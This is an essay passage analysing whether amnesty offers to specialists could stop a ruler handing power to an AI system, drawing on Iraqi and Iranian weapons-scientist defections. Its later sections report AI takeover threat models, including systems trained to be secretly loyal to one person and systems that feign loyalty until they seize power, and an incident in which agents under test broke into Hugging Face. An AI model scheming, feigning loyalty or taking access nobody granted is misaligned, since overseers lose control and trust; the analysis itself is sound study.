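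Liu (2022), in *Dissent Networks, State Repression, and Strategic Clemency for Defection*, studied the records of 7,266 people whom military courts tried for political offences between 1949 and 1991. The courts sentenced 14 per cent of them to death. About 3 per cent had turned themselves in, and Liu counts them as defectors. They still stood trial, and the judges weighed how much they had contributed. Liu also used the verdicts to work out who had recruited whom and estimate how close each member was to the leaders.

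Defecting made a death sentence about a quarter as likely, and the benefit was larger for people who knew more. Closeness to a leader raised the risk of a death sentence only among members who had not defected. Liu attributes this higher risk to the regime's fear that people close to leaders would rebuild the network. Liu's estimates imply that defecting cut the odds of a death sentence by about 62 per cent for someone with no link to a leader, and by about 85 per cent for someone whose closeness to leaders was one standard deviation above average.

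This differs from offering everyone the same amnesty, which mostly attracts the people the leader can best spare. Liu argues that ordinary members are easy to win over but know little, while leaders know the most but are too committed to defect. A regime therefore gains most from winning over the people just below the leaders. An outsider trying to stop a technical project could likewise offer more to the few engineers whose departure would do the most damage.

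Unlike an outsider, Chiang's courts could check a defector's information before rewarding him, and the same judges decided who was spared and who was executed. Liu notes that defectors still had to fear that the regime would take their information and kill them anyway. He thinks regimes reduce this fear by publicising cases of mercy and writing the exchange of mercy for information into law.

The records are incomplete because researchers built them from compensation claims by victims and their families. They also include only people who stood trial, so an informer whom the secret police kept out of court would be missing. Liu measured how the courts treated defectors, not how many people defected because they were offered mercy. Members who had committed less serious offences may also have been more willing to turn themselves in, although he controlled for several kinds of offence.

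### From rebels to a ruler's own staff

Taiwan provides a small link between the two groups, because 22 per cent of the defendants were soldiers or police officers. Liu found no clear difference in the risk of a death sentence between them and otherwise similar defendants. But the government accused these defendants of secretly helping its enemies, and it was also the one offering mercy. A foreign power or an opposition movement that approaches a ruler's officers is in a much weaker position.

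The governments in Dancy's data ran courts and police forces when they offered amnesty, and rebels still often distrusted them. An opposition like Guaidó's, which controlled neither, will usually find it even harder to be believed.

Rebels and regime officers also differ in where their families live. A rebel who accepts an amnesty can often return to relatives who live under the government that made the offer, so the radio messages could describe a welcome at home. An Iranian officer who accepted Trump's offer would have left his relatives under the government he had betrayed. Results from the LRA may therefore overstate how well a similar broadcast would work on him, even if he believed it.

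These results could be too pessimistic for insiders, because Dancy and Daniels looked at what became of the war. By that measure, an amnesty that draws away 500 of 5,000 rebels fails if the rest fight on for ten years. But if the right tenth of a computing centre's staff walked out, the work might stop the same day. The denial argument depends on which people leave and how long it takes to replace them.

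The evidence on wider bargains probably applies better to regime insiders. If amnesties help rebels mainly by making the rest of a deal believable, insiders may also want to know the rest of the deal, such as whether the army will survive and who will employ them. In cross-national research on protest, members of the elite were likewise more willing to break with a ruler when the opposition could offer them a political future.

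The timing of wartime amnesties is harder for outsiders to copy. A government fighting rebels can wait until it has inflicted heavy losses before it offers amnesty. An outsider trying to prevent a particular act, such as a handover, may have to make the offer while the leader still looks likely to survive, when his staff have the least reason to accept it.

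## Offers to weapons scientists and the people who would carry out a catastrophic order

The United States has at least twice tried to draw technical staff out of a weapons programme while the ruler who employed them was still in power. In 2002 and 2003 it wanted Iraqi scientists to leave and say what they knew. From 2005 it tried to lure away Iranian nuclear scientists to slow their programme. These are the nearest precedents for the denial argument, because the offers went to a small number of specialists rather than a whole army. In 2003 the United States also warned the Iraqis who would have had to fire chemical or biological weapons that it would punish anyone who did.

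### Interviews outside Iraq

UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, and Iraqi officials often sat in on their interviews with scientists. When the Security Council sent inspectors back in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, it gave them the right to question people in private and to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews.

TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* noted that the Council had not specified where to hold the interviews, how to get families out or how to handle asylum requests. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the inspectors, said they would not abduct anybody and were not a "defection agency".

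In January 2003 the Americans promised to permanently resettle Iraqi scientists who gave information, and said some relatives could come too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*. They gave the inspectors between 80 and 100 names and pressed Blix to start by inviting about two dozen people to Cyprus.

No Iraqi weapons scientists went abroad to be interviewed. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, found that Blix's inspectors asked to interview 38 people and held only 14 private interviews, all inside the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear side, had more success, though some of its interviews were taped. By the end of December Iraq had agreed to let weapons scientists leave if they wished, and had supplied a list of 500 experts. But the inspectors were still preparing to ask people to travel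 when they withdrew on 18 March because war was about to start. Most Iraqi scientists were therefore never invited to leave. No scientist from the weapons programmes is known to have defected during the four months of inspections.

### The Senate's offer of residence

American law then let the government admit only 100 people a year, of any nationality, in exchange for intelligence. In October 2002 senators Joe Biden and Arlen Specter introduced a bill to admit many more Iraqis. Five arms-control specialists urged senators to support it in a letter published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2002). They argued that scientists would speak freely only if they did not have to go home afterwards. They also made an early version of the denial argument, claiming that resettling "even a few dozen nuclear scientists" would devastate Saddam's ability to rebuild his nuclear programme.

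The Senate passed the 2002 bill but the House of Representatives did not act on it, as Senator Patrick Leahy complained in the Congressional Record (2003). In January 2003 Biden and his co-sponsors introduced a new bill, the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003*, which covered up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. Their spouses, children, parents and other relatives could also come and did not count towards the limit. The limit matched an American estimate that about 500 of the 18,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in the programmes had significant information.

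The bill offered less security than the headline suggested. The attorney general would decide whom to admit, and no court could review his decision. An applicant needed critical and reliable information, and had to be in danger because he had provided it. He also had to give up most of his right to contest deportation until he became a permanent resident, which was also up to the attorney general. A chemist in Baghdad could not have known in advance whether he qualified. If the weapons no longer existed, he might also have had trouble convincing officials who were sure they did.

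The bill never became law. Agres reported in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* that the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 March 2003, one day after the United States attacked Iraq. It went to the House Judiciary Committee on 24 March. The last step listed on LegiList, a bill-tracking website, is its referral to the immigration subcommittee, and a bill lapses if both chambers have not passed it by the end of that Congress. But an administration official had said in January that the government had other legal ways to grant the scientists residence, so the bill's failure does not explain why none of them left.

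### Why scientists refused to talk in private

Faleh Hassan Hamza directed the Al-Razi factory, which developed lasers for the military, and inspectors searched his house in January 2003. According to an AFP report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, he said that an American inspector waited until the Iraqi official left the room for three minutes, then asked whether he was "seeking an alternative" and suggested that he take his diabetic wife abroad for treatment and stay there. He refused, compared her methods to the mafia's, and said that Iraqis would rather be beggars at home than kings abroad.

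Hamza was speaking to reporters in Baghdad, where he could hardly have said he was tempted, though his pride may have been real. Even a scientist who wanted to leave would have had to trust a stranger after a three-minute conversation, and then ask the Iraqi authorities to let his wife travel.

Private interviews were themselves dangerous for the scientists. An Iraqi academic whom the inspectors wanted to see alone insisted on having a government official in the room. Otherwise, if the inspectors had found something a week later, he could not have proved that he had kept quiet. Leahy told the Senate that many people thought the scientists feared execution. Blix worried about what would happen to members of their extended families who stayed behind, and some observers thought that only permanent asylum could outweigh the fear of later revenge.

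By early 2003 scientists also had a good reason to wait. If the Americans were about to remove Saddam, a scientist could talk to them in a few months without crossing a border or endangering his relatives. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme for enriching uranium, had kept documents and parts buried in his Baghdad garden since the early 1990s. He gave them to the Americans a few months after the invasion began and later moved to the United States.

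### Hussein Kamel

The most senior specialist to leave Iraq had done so eight years earlier, without any offer. Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ran the military industries, including the secret weapons programmes. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both Saddam's daughters. The Independent's *Iraqi traitors fly home to death* reported that he feared Saddam's son Uday would try to kill him. The two had been fighting over money and power, and the Middle East Quarterly adds that Uday had begun to interfere in weapons production, which Kamel regarded as his own domain.

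On 22 August he spoke to the chief UN inspector, Rolf Ekeus, for about three hours. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the inspectors' record of the conversation, he said that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons, that no biological weapons or missiles remained, and that there had been no nuclear weapons. Iraq had kept the means to start again, including blueprints for enriching uranium, stored on microfiche, and blueprints and moulds for missiles. Staff had taken documents home on instructions, and in January 2003 inspectors found more than 2,000 pages on enriching uranium with lasers in a scientist's house, evidently Hamza's.

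Squassoni calls Kamel's flight an intelligence windfall, especially about biological weapons. It also made Saddam's government disclose more, because the government could no longer count on keeping these secrets. Officials led the inspectors to a large store of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them at his farm, a claim he dismissed as a joke.

It had less effect on Iraq's ability to make weapons. He said the weapons had been gone for years when he left. The people who knew how to rebuild them stayed, and he mentioned that one of his former subordinates had since become a minister. His most important claim also failed to change American policy, since the United States invaded in 2003 to get rid of weapons he had said no longer existed.

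Kamel ended up worse off than if he had kept quiet. In The Independent's view, he could have traded his secrets for a comfortable exile, but he told everything in his first days in Amman, and the Americans then had no reason to help him leave Jordan. King Hussein wanted him gone, and the Iraqi opposition would not accept him. Saddam sent him a formal offer of total immunity. According to The Independent's *Vengeance is family affair for Saddam*, a visitor asked Kamel the day before he returned to Iraq whether it was safe. He said he was not sure, but preferred to go back after the way Jordan had treated him.

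The Los Angeles Times' *Future Unclear as Hussein's Son-in-Law Returns to Iraq* reported that Hussein Kamel drove back to Iraq on a Tuesday in February 1996 with his family and about 30 fellow defectors. Saddam pardoned him and his brother, according to NPR's *Kamel Back* (1996). That Friday, armed men killed Kamel and two of his brothers. Iraqi television said that young relatives were responsible, so Saddam could claim that the state had kept its word.

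An outsider who wants a specialist to stop working has a reason to look after him for longer than one who wants only information, because the specialist could go home and resume the work. That reason disappears when the leader falls or the project ends, but it is still a better basis for a promise than gratitude.

### The Brain Drain

In 2005 the CIA began a programme that officers called "the Brain Drain". According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect* (2007), the agency listed dozens of Iranians whose removal it judged would do most to slow or stop Iran's nuclear programme. Earlier CIA efforts to win over foreign scientists had mostly sought information rather than trying to weaken the programmes they left.

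The White House and the CIA argued over how widely to spread the offer. Officials at the National Security Council wanted word to travel through Iranian networks that the United States would help people leave. CIA officers kept the programme narrow because they did not want to alert Iranian intelligence and suspected that some apparent defectors would be decoys. They approached scientists through contacts inside Iran, sometimes with three intermediaries in between.

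This secrecy had a drawback, as it did for the ten engineers in the earlier example. The Brain Drain could persuade individuals to leave, but it could not have persuaded a whole laboratory to leave together.

Scientists were also hard to reach alone, because their government sent guards with those it let attend conferences abroad. Golden's *How the CIA Staged Sham Academic Conferences to Thwart Iran Nuclear Program* describes how the agency paid for whole conferences, at $500,000 to $2 million each, through businessmen who hid its role from the academic hosts. In one case, kitchen staff the CIA had recruited poisoned the guards' food to keep them in the bathroom. In another, an officer knocked on a scientist's hotel door while the guards slept and told him to fetch the ice bucket so that he would have an excuse if they woke.

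The agency offered to bring wives and children to the United States, support the family for years and pay for the children's education. Some specialists cared just as much about their work. An engineer who had assembled centrifuges agreed to defect only if he could take a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had left without his diplomas, so professors tested him orally, and he later earned the degree. A scientist who had agreed to defect might still change his mind, and one former officer described "constantly re-recruiting the guy".

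In 2026 Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, gave a harsher account to The New Yorker. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* reprints part of the article. Chalker said he usually had about ten minutes to offer a scientist and his family a new life and tell him that someone would kill him if he refused. Three-quarters of those he approached eventually agreed to cooperate. The reporter found no evidence that the United States had carried out such killings, but Israel was assassinating Iranian scientists. A former senior official said it mattered only that the scientists believed the threat.

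The earlier inequality suggests why a promise might not have been enough. Suppose a scientist at a foreign conference has a good route and trusts the promise, so leaving is worth 33.2. He thinks his government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so staying is worth 90 before counting any risk of being killed. If he thinks refusing the offer will get him killed with probability *d*, staying is worth 90 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d*. He leaves only if *d* is above about 30 per cent.

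SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* points out that Chalker wanted to repair his reputation and find new clients, but it also says the reporter corroborated the main elements of his story. Killing a civilian scientist would violate international law, so a government that takes amnesty seriously could not openly copy this method.

### Whether the nuclear programme slowed

By late 2007 fewer than six well-placed Iranians had left under the programme, none of them essential, according to the Los Angeles Times. A former official involved in the operation conceded that Iran, like any country, had replacements for them, but added, "But we did slow the program." A former intelligence officer told Golden that enough scientists eventually defected to hinder Iran's weapons work. Chalker's success rate would fit the low number if he had approached few people by 2007, or if he counted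 scientists who left later or cooperated without leaving.

These claims all come from people with an interest in the programme's success, and none of them estimated how long the delay was. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, two years before the Brain Drain started. If they were right, the defections can only have slowed uranium enrichment and related work. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, though it might have installed them sooner if the defectors had stayed.

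The defectors' knowledge may have mattered more than their absence. The Washington Institute reports that they provided enough information for the United States to build accurate life-size replicas of Iranian nuclear facilities. Chalker said he helped obtain information that laid the groundwork for Stuxnet, a cyberattack that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. Sabotage, sanctions and assassinations overlapped with the defections, so the share of any delay that came from losing staff is hard to estimate.

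The assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists are a harsher test of how losing specialists affects a nuclear program. Attackers killed four between 2010 and 2012, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

### Deputies, documents and compartments

A large weapons programme can survive losing important people partly because it has several groups working on the same problem. Kamel told the inspectors that two Iraqi teams had developed the same kind of missile fuse in parallel, under different generals. Two other men had each designed a missile, one in steel and one in aluminium. Iraq also pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once. If one team leader had left, the other team would have kept working. Even if both had left, Kamel's stock of blueprints would have helped the next engineer.

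Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. He returned to Iran in 2010 and claimed that the CIA had abducted him, while American officials said he had come willingly. Iran hanged him in 2016. Sadjadpour (2010), an Iran specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that Amiri had played a major role in the nuclear programme, and said it was too compartmentalised for people like him to reveal much.

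Compartmentalising a weapons programme protects its secrets but can make its staff harder to replace, because colleagues cannot immediately take over a component that only one engineer understands. Iran had years to solve this by training successors. The evidence from both countries therefore applies mainly to slow programmes with many qualified staff. Paul Pillar, a CIA veteran quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, warns against expecting much from the loss of any one person.

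Neither case tested the claim in the 2002 letter that a few dozen departures would be devastating. Iraq lost nobody during the inspections, and Iran lost fewer than six people in the first two years of the Brain Drain.

### Warnings to the people who would fire

An outsider who fears a particular order can also appeal to the people who would carry it out. On 17 March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. In the same speech he told Iraqi soldiers and officials not to destroy oil wells or obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction. He said the United States would prosecute war crimes and following orders would be no defence. Along with general appeals to surrender, coalition aircraft dropped leaflets warning that any unit using such weapons would face severe retribution and that its commander would be held responsible.

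Heeding these warnings is much easier than accepting an offer of asylum, because a man doesn't have to escape, abandon his family or trust anybody's promise. He only has to avoid doing one thing, and he may be able to do that quietly by reporting that the shells are damaged or the radio has failed. The law also supports the threat, whereas it often undermines an amnesty.

Let *r* be the chance that the leader's men kill the officer for refusing, and *t* the chance that the victors find and punish him for obeying if the leader falls. If the two punishments are equally bad for him, he refuses when *r* is less than (1 − *q*) × *t*, where *q* is again the leader's chance of survival.

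| Leader's chance of survival (*q*) | Chance that the victors punish him (*t*) | He refuses if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A believable warning raises *t*, and it has the most effect when the leader is close to losing power, which is also when he is most tempted to gamble. An officer who has already committed serious crimes may respond less, since he expects punishment either way. The calculation leaves out conscience and any reward for obeying.

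We cannot learn from Iraq whether such warnings work, because it had no chemical or biological weapons ready to use. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had apparently not resumed production. Bush told Saddam's men to disobey any order to use such weapons, but none would have been used even if every commander had ignored him.

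Oil wells come a little closer to a test of whether such offers work, since Iraqi troops could have burned them. They set fire to more than 600 in Kuwait in 1991 but only about ten in southern Iraq in 2003. But coalition troops seized the southern fields within days, and Saddam may not have wanted to destroy wells he still hoped to keep.

Iraq had chemical weapons in 1991 but did not use them against the coalition. President George H. W. Bush had sent Saddam a letter threatening severe consequences if he used chemical weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Saddam burned the oil fields anyway. Kamel said Iraq's leaders had decided against chemical weapons because they expected nuclear retaliation. If so, the threat deterred the leaders, and no commander had to choose whether to obey an order to use the weapons. The leaders also still had power to lose, because the coalition stopped after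 freeing Kuwait and Saddam stayed in power another twelve years.

In March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered his officials to destroy Germany's factories, bridges, railways and other installations before the Allies could take them. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, travelled around persuading commanders and local officials to leave them standing, and much of Germany's industry survived. Speer told this story while he was on trial for his life and exaggerated his part in it. The Allies had not offered these men an amnesty, but most of them could see that the war was lost, and they would have to live in Germany afterwards.

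## Which staff a leader needs to hand power to an AI system

Hitler could not destroy Germany's industry in 1945 without the help of officials all over the country, and many of them quietly withheld it. A leader who wanted to hand power to an AI system would probably need far fewer people. Amnesty offers that persuade those people to refuse could stop him only if he cannot replace them, and AI is taking over a growing share of technical work.

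### The jobs in a handover

No ruler has publicly tried to hand power to an AI system, so any list of the staff needed has to start from how companies run AI systems and how armies operate weapons.

The leader first needs a capable model. Very few governments could train one as good as those of the leading companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken on $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But the leader could rent access to a model through a front company. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, so some unwelcome customers evidently get through, although the company can cut them off when it finds them. He could also try to steal a model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of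 risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors about hackers working for foreign states and people who might take a job there under a false identity. It would be simplest to download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained files for anyone to use. One competent engineer can do that, and a specialist can retrain the model if it refuses the leader's orders.

Running the data centres takes electricians, network technicians and people who replace broken parts. Banks and telephone companies employ such people in most countries, and contractors already do much of the work. A leader who runs one model for his own government, rather than for millions of customers, may need only a few racks of servers. An AI system can monitor temperatures and move work away from a failing machine, but a person has to replace the machine.

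Connecting the model to weapons, networks and government offices takes the rarest knowledge. A missile battery, a customs database and a police radio network each have their own software, often old and badly documented, and only a handful of people may know how to control each of them safely. An engineer hired from abroad could need weeks to learn what they already know. The foreign firm that built the system might connect it sooner, if it were still willing to send staff. An AI system can write the connecting software, but it can't look up details that nobody wrote down. Armies also often keep weapons networks separate from the internet, so someone has to go to the site and make the connection by hand.

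Granting the system authority takes the fewest people. An administrator gives it an account with the right permissions, or a general tells his officers to obey its instructions. The administrator is easy to replace, because the leader can order him to hand over the password. The crew that fires a weapon is harder to replace. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that military AI systems at the time only followed instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping their use legal. Those operators can refuse a machine's order, as they can a colonel's. An AI system might also obtain access that nobody granted it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

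The technicians in the data centres and the engineers who connected the system then have to do most of the maintenance. They would notice, for instance, if the model was misreading a radar feed after a software update.

### Before and after the handover

An outsider most needs to persuade the connecting engineers. Suppose a ministry has the staff shown in the table (the numbers are invented), and each person independently has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an amnesty and leaving. A job stops only if everyone who can do it leaves, since one person can usually keep it going slowly.

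| Job | People who can do it | Chance that all of them leave |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | 20 | about one in a million |
| Running the data centres | 50 | practically zero |
| Connecting the model | 4 | 6 per cent |
| Granting authority | 2 | 25 per cent |

The two administrators are less of a weak point than they look, because the leader can take their passwords before they go. If that happens, there is only a 6 per cent chance of stopping the handover even when half of the 76 staff leave. If the outsider instead concentrates on the four connecting engineers and each has an 80 per cent chance of leaving, the chance of stopping the handover is 41 per cent, because all four must leave. If the four will only leave together, and the same offer has an 80 per cent chance of persuading them as a group, the chance is 80 per cent.

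Once the staff who connect the model have finished, the leader no longer needs them, so their departure matters much less, though they can still tell foreign governments how the system works. If he sees them preparing to leave before then, he may hurry to finish while they are still there. He needs the data-centre staff for longer, but a leader who expects to fall within weeks does not need machines that last for years. If 1 per cent of the processors failed each week and nobody replaced them, 90 per cent would still work after ten weeks. Afghanistan's air force had lost most of its contracted mechanics by June 2021 but still had 12 attack helicopters to send to Kabul in mid-August.

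After a handover, an outsider offering amnesty might want some of the staff to stay. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI behaving as intended, and someone has to be there to use it. An engineer who knows how to disconnect the missile batteries is more useful to the outsider at his post than in exile, so an offer that tells him to leave becomes counterproductive once the system is running, and the outsider may not know when that happens.

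### The case that staff are becoming dispensable

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. They argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has historically been a crucial check on rulers. AI systems could remove that check if their makers trained them to be loyal to a single person.

In one scenario, tension rises between two countries. Military officials buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to give the robots orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. The robots therefore sometimes obey illegal orders, including orders that help him seize power. A leader would not have to automate the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few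 battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

They describe the same process inside a company that develops AI. Its chief executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. When an army buys that next generation, nobody who could have reported the secret loyalty has been involved in creating it. The insiders in this case would be the company's staff, and an amnesty offer would arrive after they had lost their jobs.

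If the three researchers are right, an amnesty for soldiers or engineers will eventually achieve nothing, because the leader won't need either. But they are writing about systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they say such systems are far beyond those of April 2025. Most of their scenarios also take years, while a cornered leader has weeks. He can hand over only what his country has already automated, so he will still need launcher crews if their work hasn't been automated.

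They also think a leader is less likely to use an AI system that is obviously misaligned. The denial argument is about the exceptional ruler who is so close to losing everything that he uses one anyway. They think a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal might succeed until the systems took power themselves.

Technical work is changing quickly, judging by companies' figures for AI-written code. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the prospectus for the company's public share offering. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also uses Claude in experiments, training-data preparation and safety tests, so each version helps build the next. Mowshowitz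 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the company's core business plan. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026)).

AI agents also need less help than they did. Anthropic found that its employees stepped in an average of 3.3 times per session with Claude Code, its programming agent, in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same period, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

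All these numbers come from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code was used unchanged, and no outsider has checked the figure. EconoTimes also cites a survey of 1,149 programmers and managers of programmers by the software company Sonar. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025. This measure is older and broader, but it suggests that the leading laboratories are not typical, and a ministry's engineers are probably further behind.

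A ministry could benefit from the laboratories' progress without employing any of their staff, because it can download new open-weight models as they appear. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said that its newest open-weight model scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of ability, while the best closed model scored 58. The leader needs only a model that can do the particular job, even if better ones exist.

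### Where people are still needed

While Claude was taking over its coding, Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. This does not show that AI development requires thousands of people, because a company whose revenue rises so fast hires for many reasons, and the technical share of its staff fell. But so far AI has not allowed Anthropic, the company most exposed to it, to manage with fewer people. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a popular misreading of the finding that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. That figure is a share of code, and it does not show how many engineers the company could do without.

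In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, based on personnel records, usage data and 17 interviews. By August the agents that employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent about 80 per cent of that time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. Setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the next spring. The Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) says that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have filled more than half the working week. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described "an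 army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

These figures probably overstate how much a reckless leader would need people. An agent that finishes a task in the evening may wait until its user comes back, and much of employees' work is checking what the agents did. A leader who has accepted the risk of a disaster can skip most of that checking. According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says in a later version of its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to use Claude *safely* to build successive models without meaningful human oversight, but such a leader may care little about safety.

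But checking also catches mistakes that would make the system useless to him, such as a faulty link that makes a battery fire at his own aircraft. Anthropic found in its usage data that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes the same pattern in a million conversations and a million records of business use from November 2025. Later models surely fail less often, but connecting a model to an old weapon with no manual and nowhere to practise is the kind of long, unfamiliar task where failures were most common.

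Automation may also make the remaining staff more important for a time. Anthropic still hires engineers, but beginners fell from 27 per cent of its new technical staff in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026, and managers now look for judgement and the ability to work independently. If a ministry's connecting team shrank in the same way from 20 people to 3, with agents doing the rest, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of leaving, the chance of losing the whole team would rise from about one in a million to one in eight. The outsider would have fewer people to reach, and each engineer would have only two colleagues to wait for. But the leader could also pay three engineers very well and keep their families close to him much more easily than he could with twenty. If he ever needs no engineers, this part of the denial argument fails.

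A leader will still need chips and electricity. Even Anthropic depends on other companies for its computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, whose data centres use Nvidia chips. Most of this spending is for training new models and serving customers, so a leader with one downloaded model needs a tiny fraction of it. But he probably cannot make the chips, and foreign governments can stop the sales, cut off any computing he rents abroad or bomb his power stations without persuading a single engineer to leave. An embargo works slowly, since the chips he already has keep running, and Iran's hidden buyers showed in 2025 and 2026 that a lot of military equipment can get through one.

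### When AI staff act together

The denial argument also depends on the specialists leaving together, and AI staff have shown they can organise quickly. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

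Each employee could see how many others had signed, which solved much the same problem as the loudspeaker in the canteen. Microsoft's offer meant nobody risked unemployment, and the employees also had a planned sale of their shares to protect. But the staff used their power to rescue a leader, so this is poor evidence that they would abandon one, especially if he were still paying them well.

Employees have since explicitly addressed the coordination problem in their campaigns. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter urging limits on the military use of AI, while the American defence department was pressing their companies to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as TechRadar's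 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.

A larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), over 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and 1,324 at the start of August (Willison, 2026).

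The signatures are weak evidence of what staff would do against their employers' wishes, because their employers largely agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also published a statement in support, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked for a future ability to slow down, and none of them had to stop work to sign.

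People who objected more strongly left one at a time. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, saying the laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) also quotes Joe Benton, another researcher who had recently quit, as saying there was no way to oversee AI systems at the scale the company was training them. Their departures drew much attention, but the company has more than 5,000 employees and can replace two researchers.

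In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for allegedly sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had acted within the working norms of the time and that OpenAI's public handling of the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand. OpenAI's staff had forced their board to give way in 2023, but three dismissals were apparently enough to make some of them cautious.

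### A laboratory and a ministry under siege

An engineer who resigns from a laboratory in San Francisco can leave freely, and other companies will compete to hire him. In the earlier inequality, *e* is therefore 1 and the capture term drops out. If he values the new job as much as the old one (*S* = *L* = 100) and is 90 per cent sure that he will get it, he leaves unless his current leader has more than a 90 per cent chance of surviving. By comparison, the officer with a guarded route and a trusted promise left only if his leader's chance of surviving was below 4 per cent.

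Engineers in a besieged ministry also can't organise as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. An open letter with 700 names would give the security service a list of people to arrest. Reza Pahlavi's supporters in the Iranian government signed up privately, presumably for that reason. The OpenAI example is therefore more relevant to a handover attempted by a company's own chief executive or an elected president. For that case, Forethought recommends protecting whistleblowers and letting employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. At Anthropic, the seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so the staff would have to rely on refusing to work.

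If a leader rents an AI model, the company that provides it can cut him off, and its staff can demand that it does. If his foreign ministry runs its own downloaded copy, the people who built the model have no control over how he uses it, so their refusal would have little effect. An outsider who wants to stop him then has to persuade the ministry's own engineers to refuse.

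## How an amnesty offer could make a reckless handover more likely

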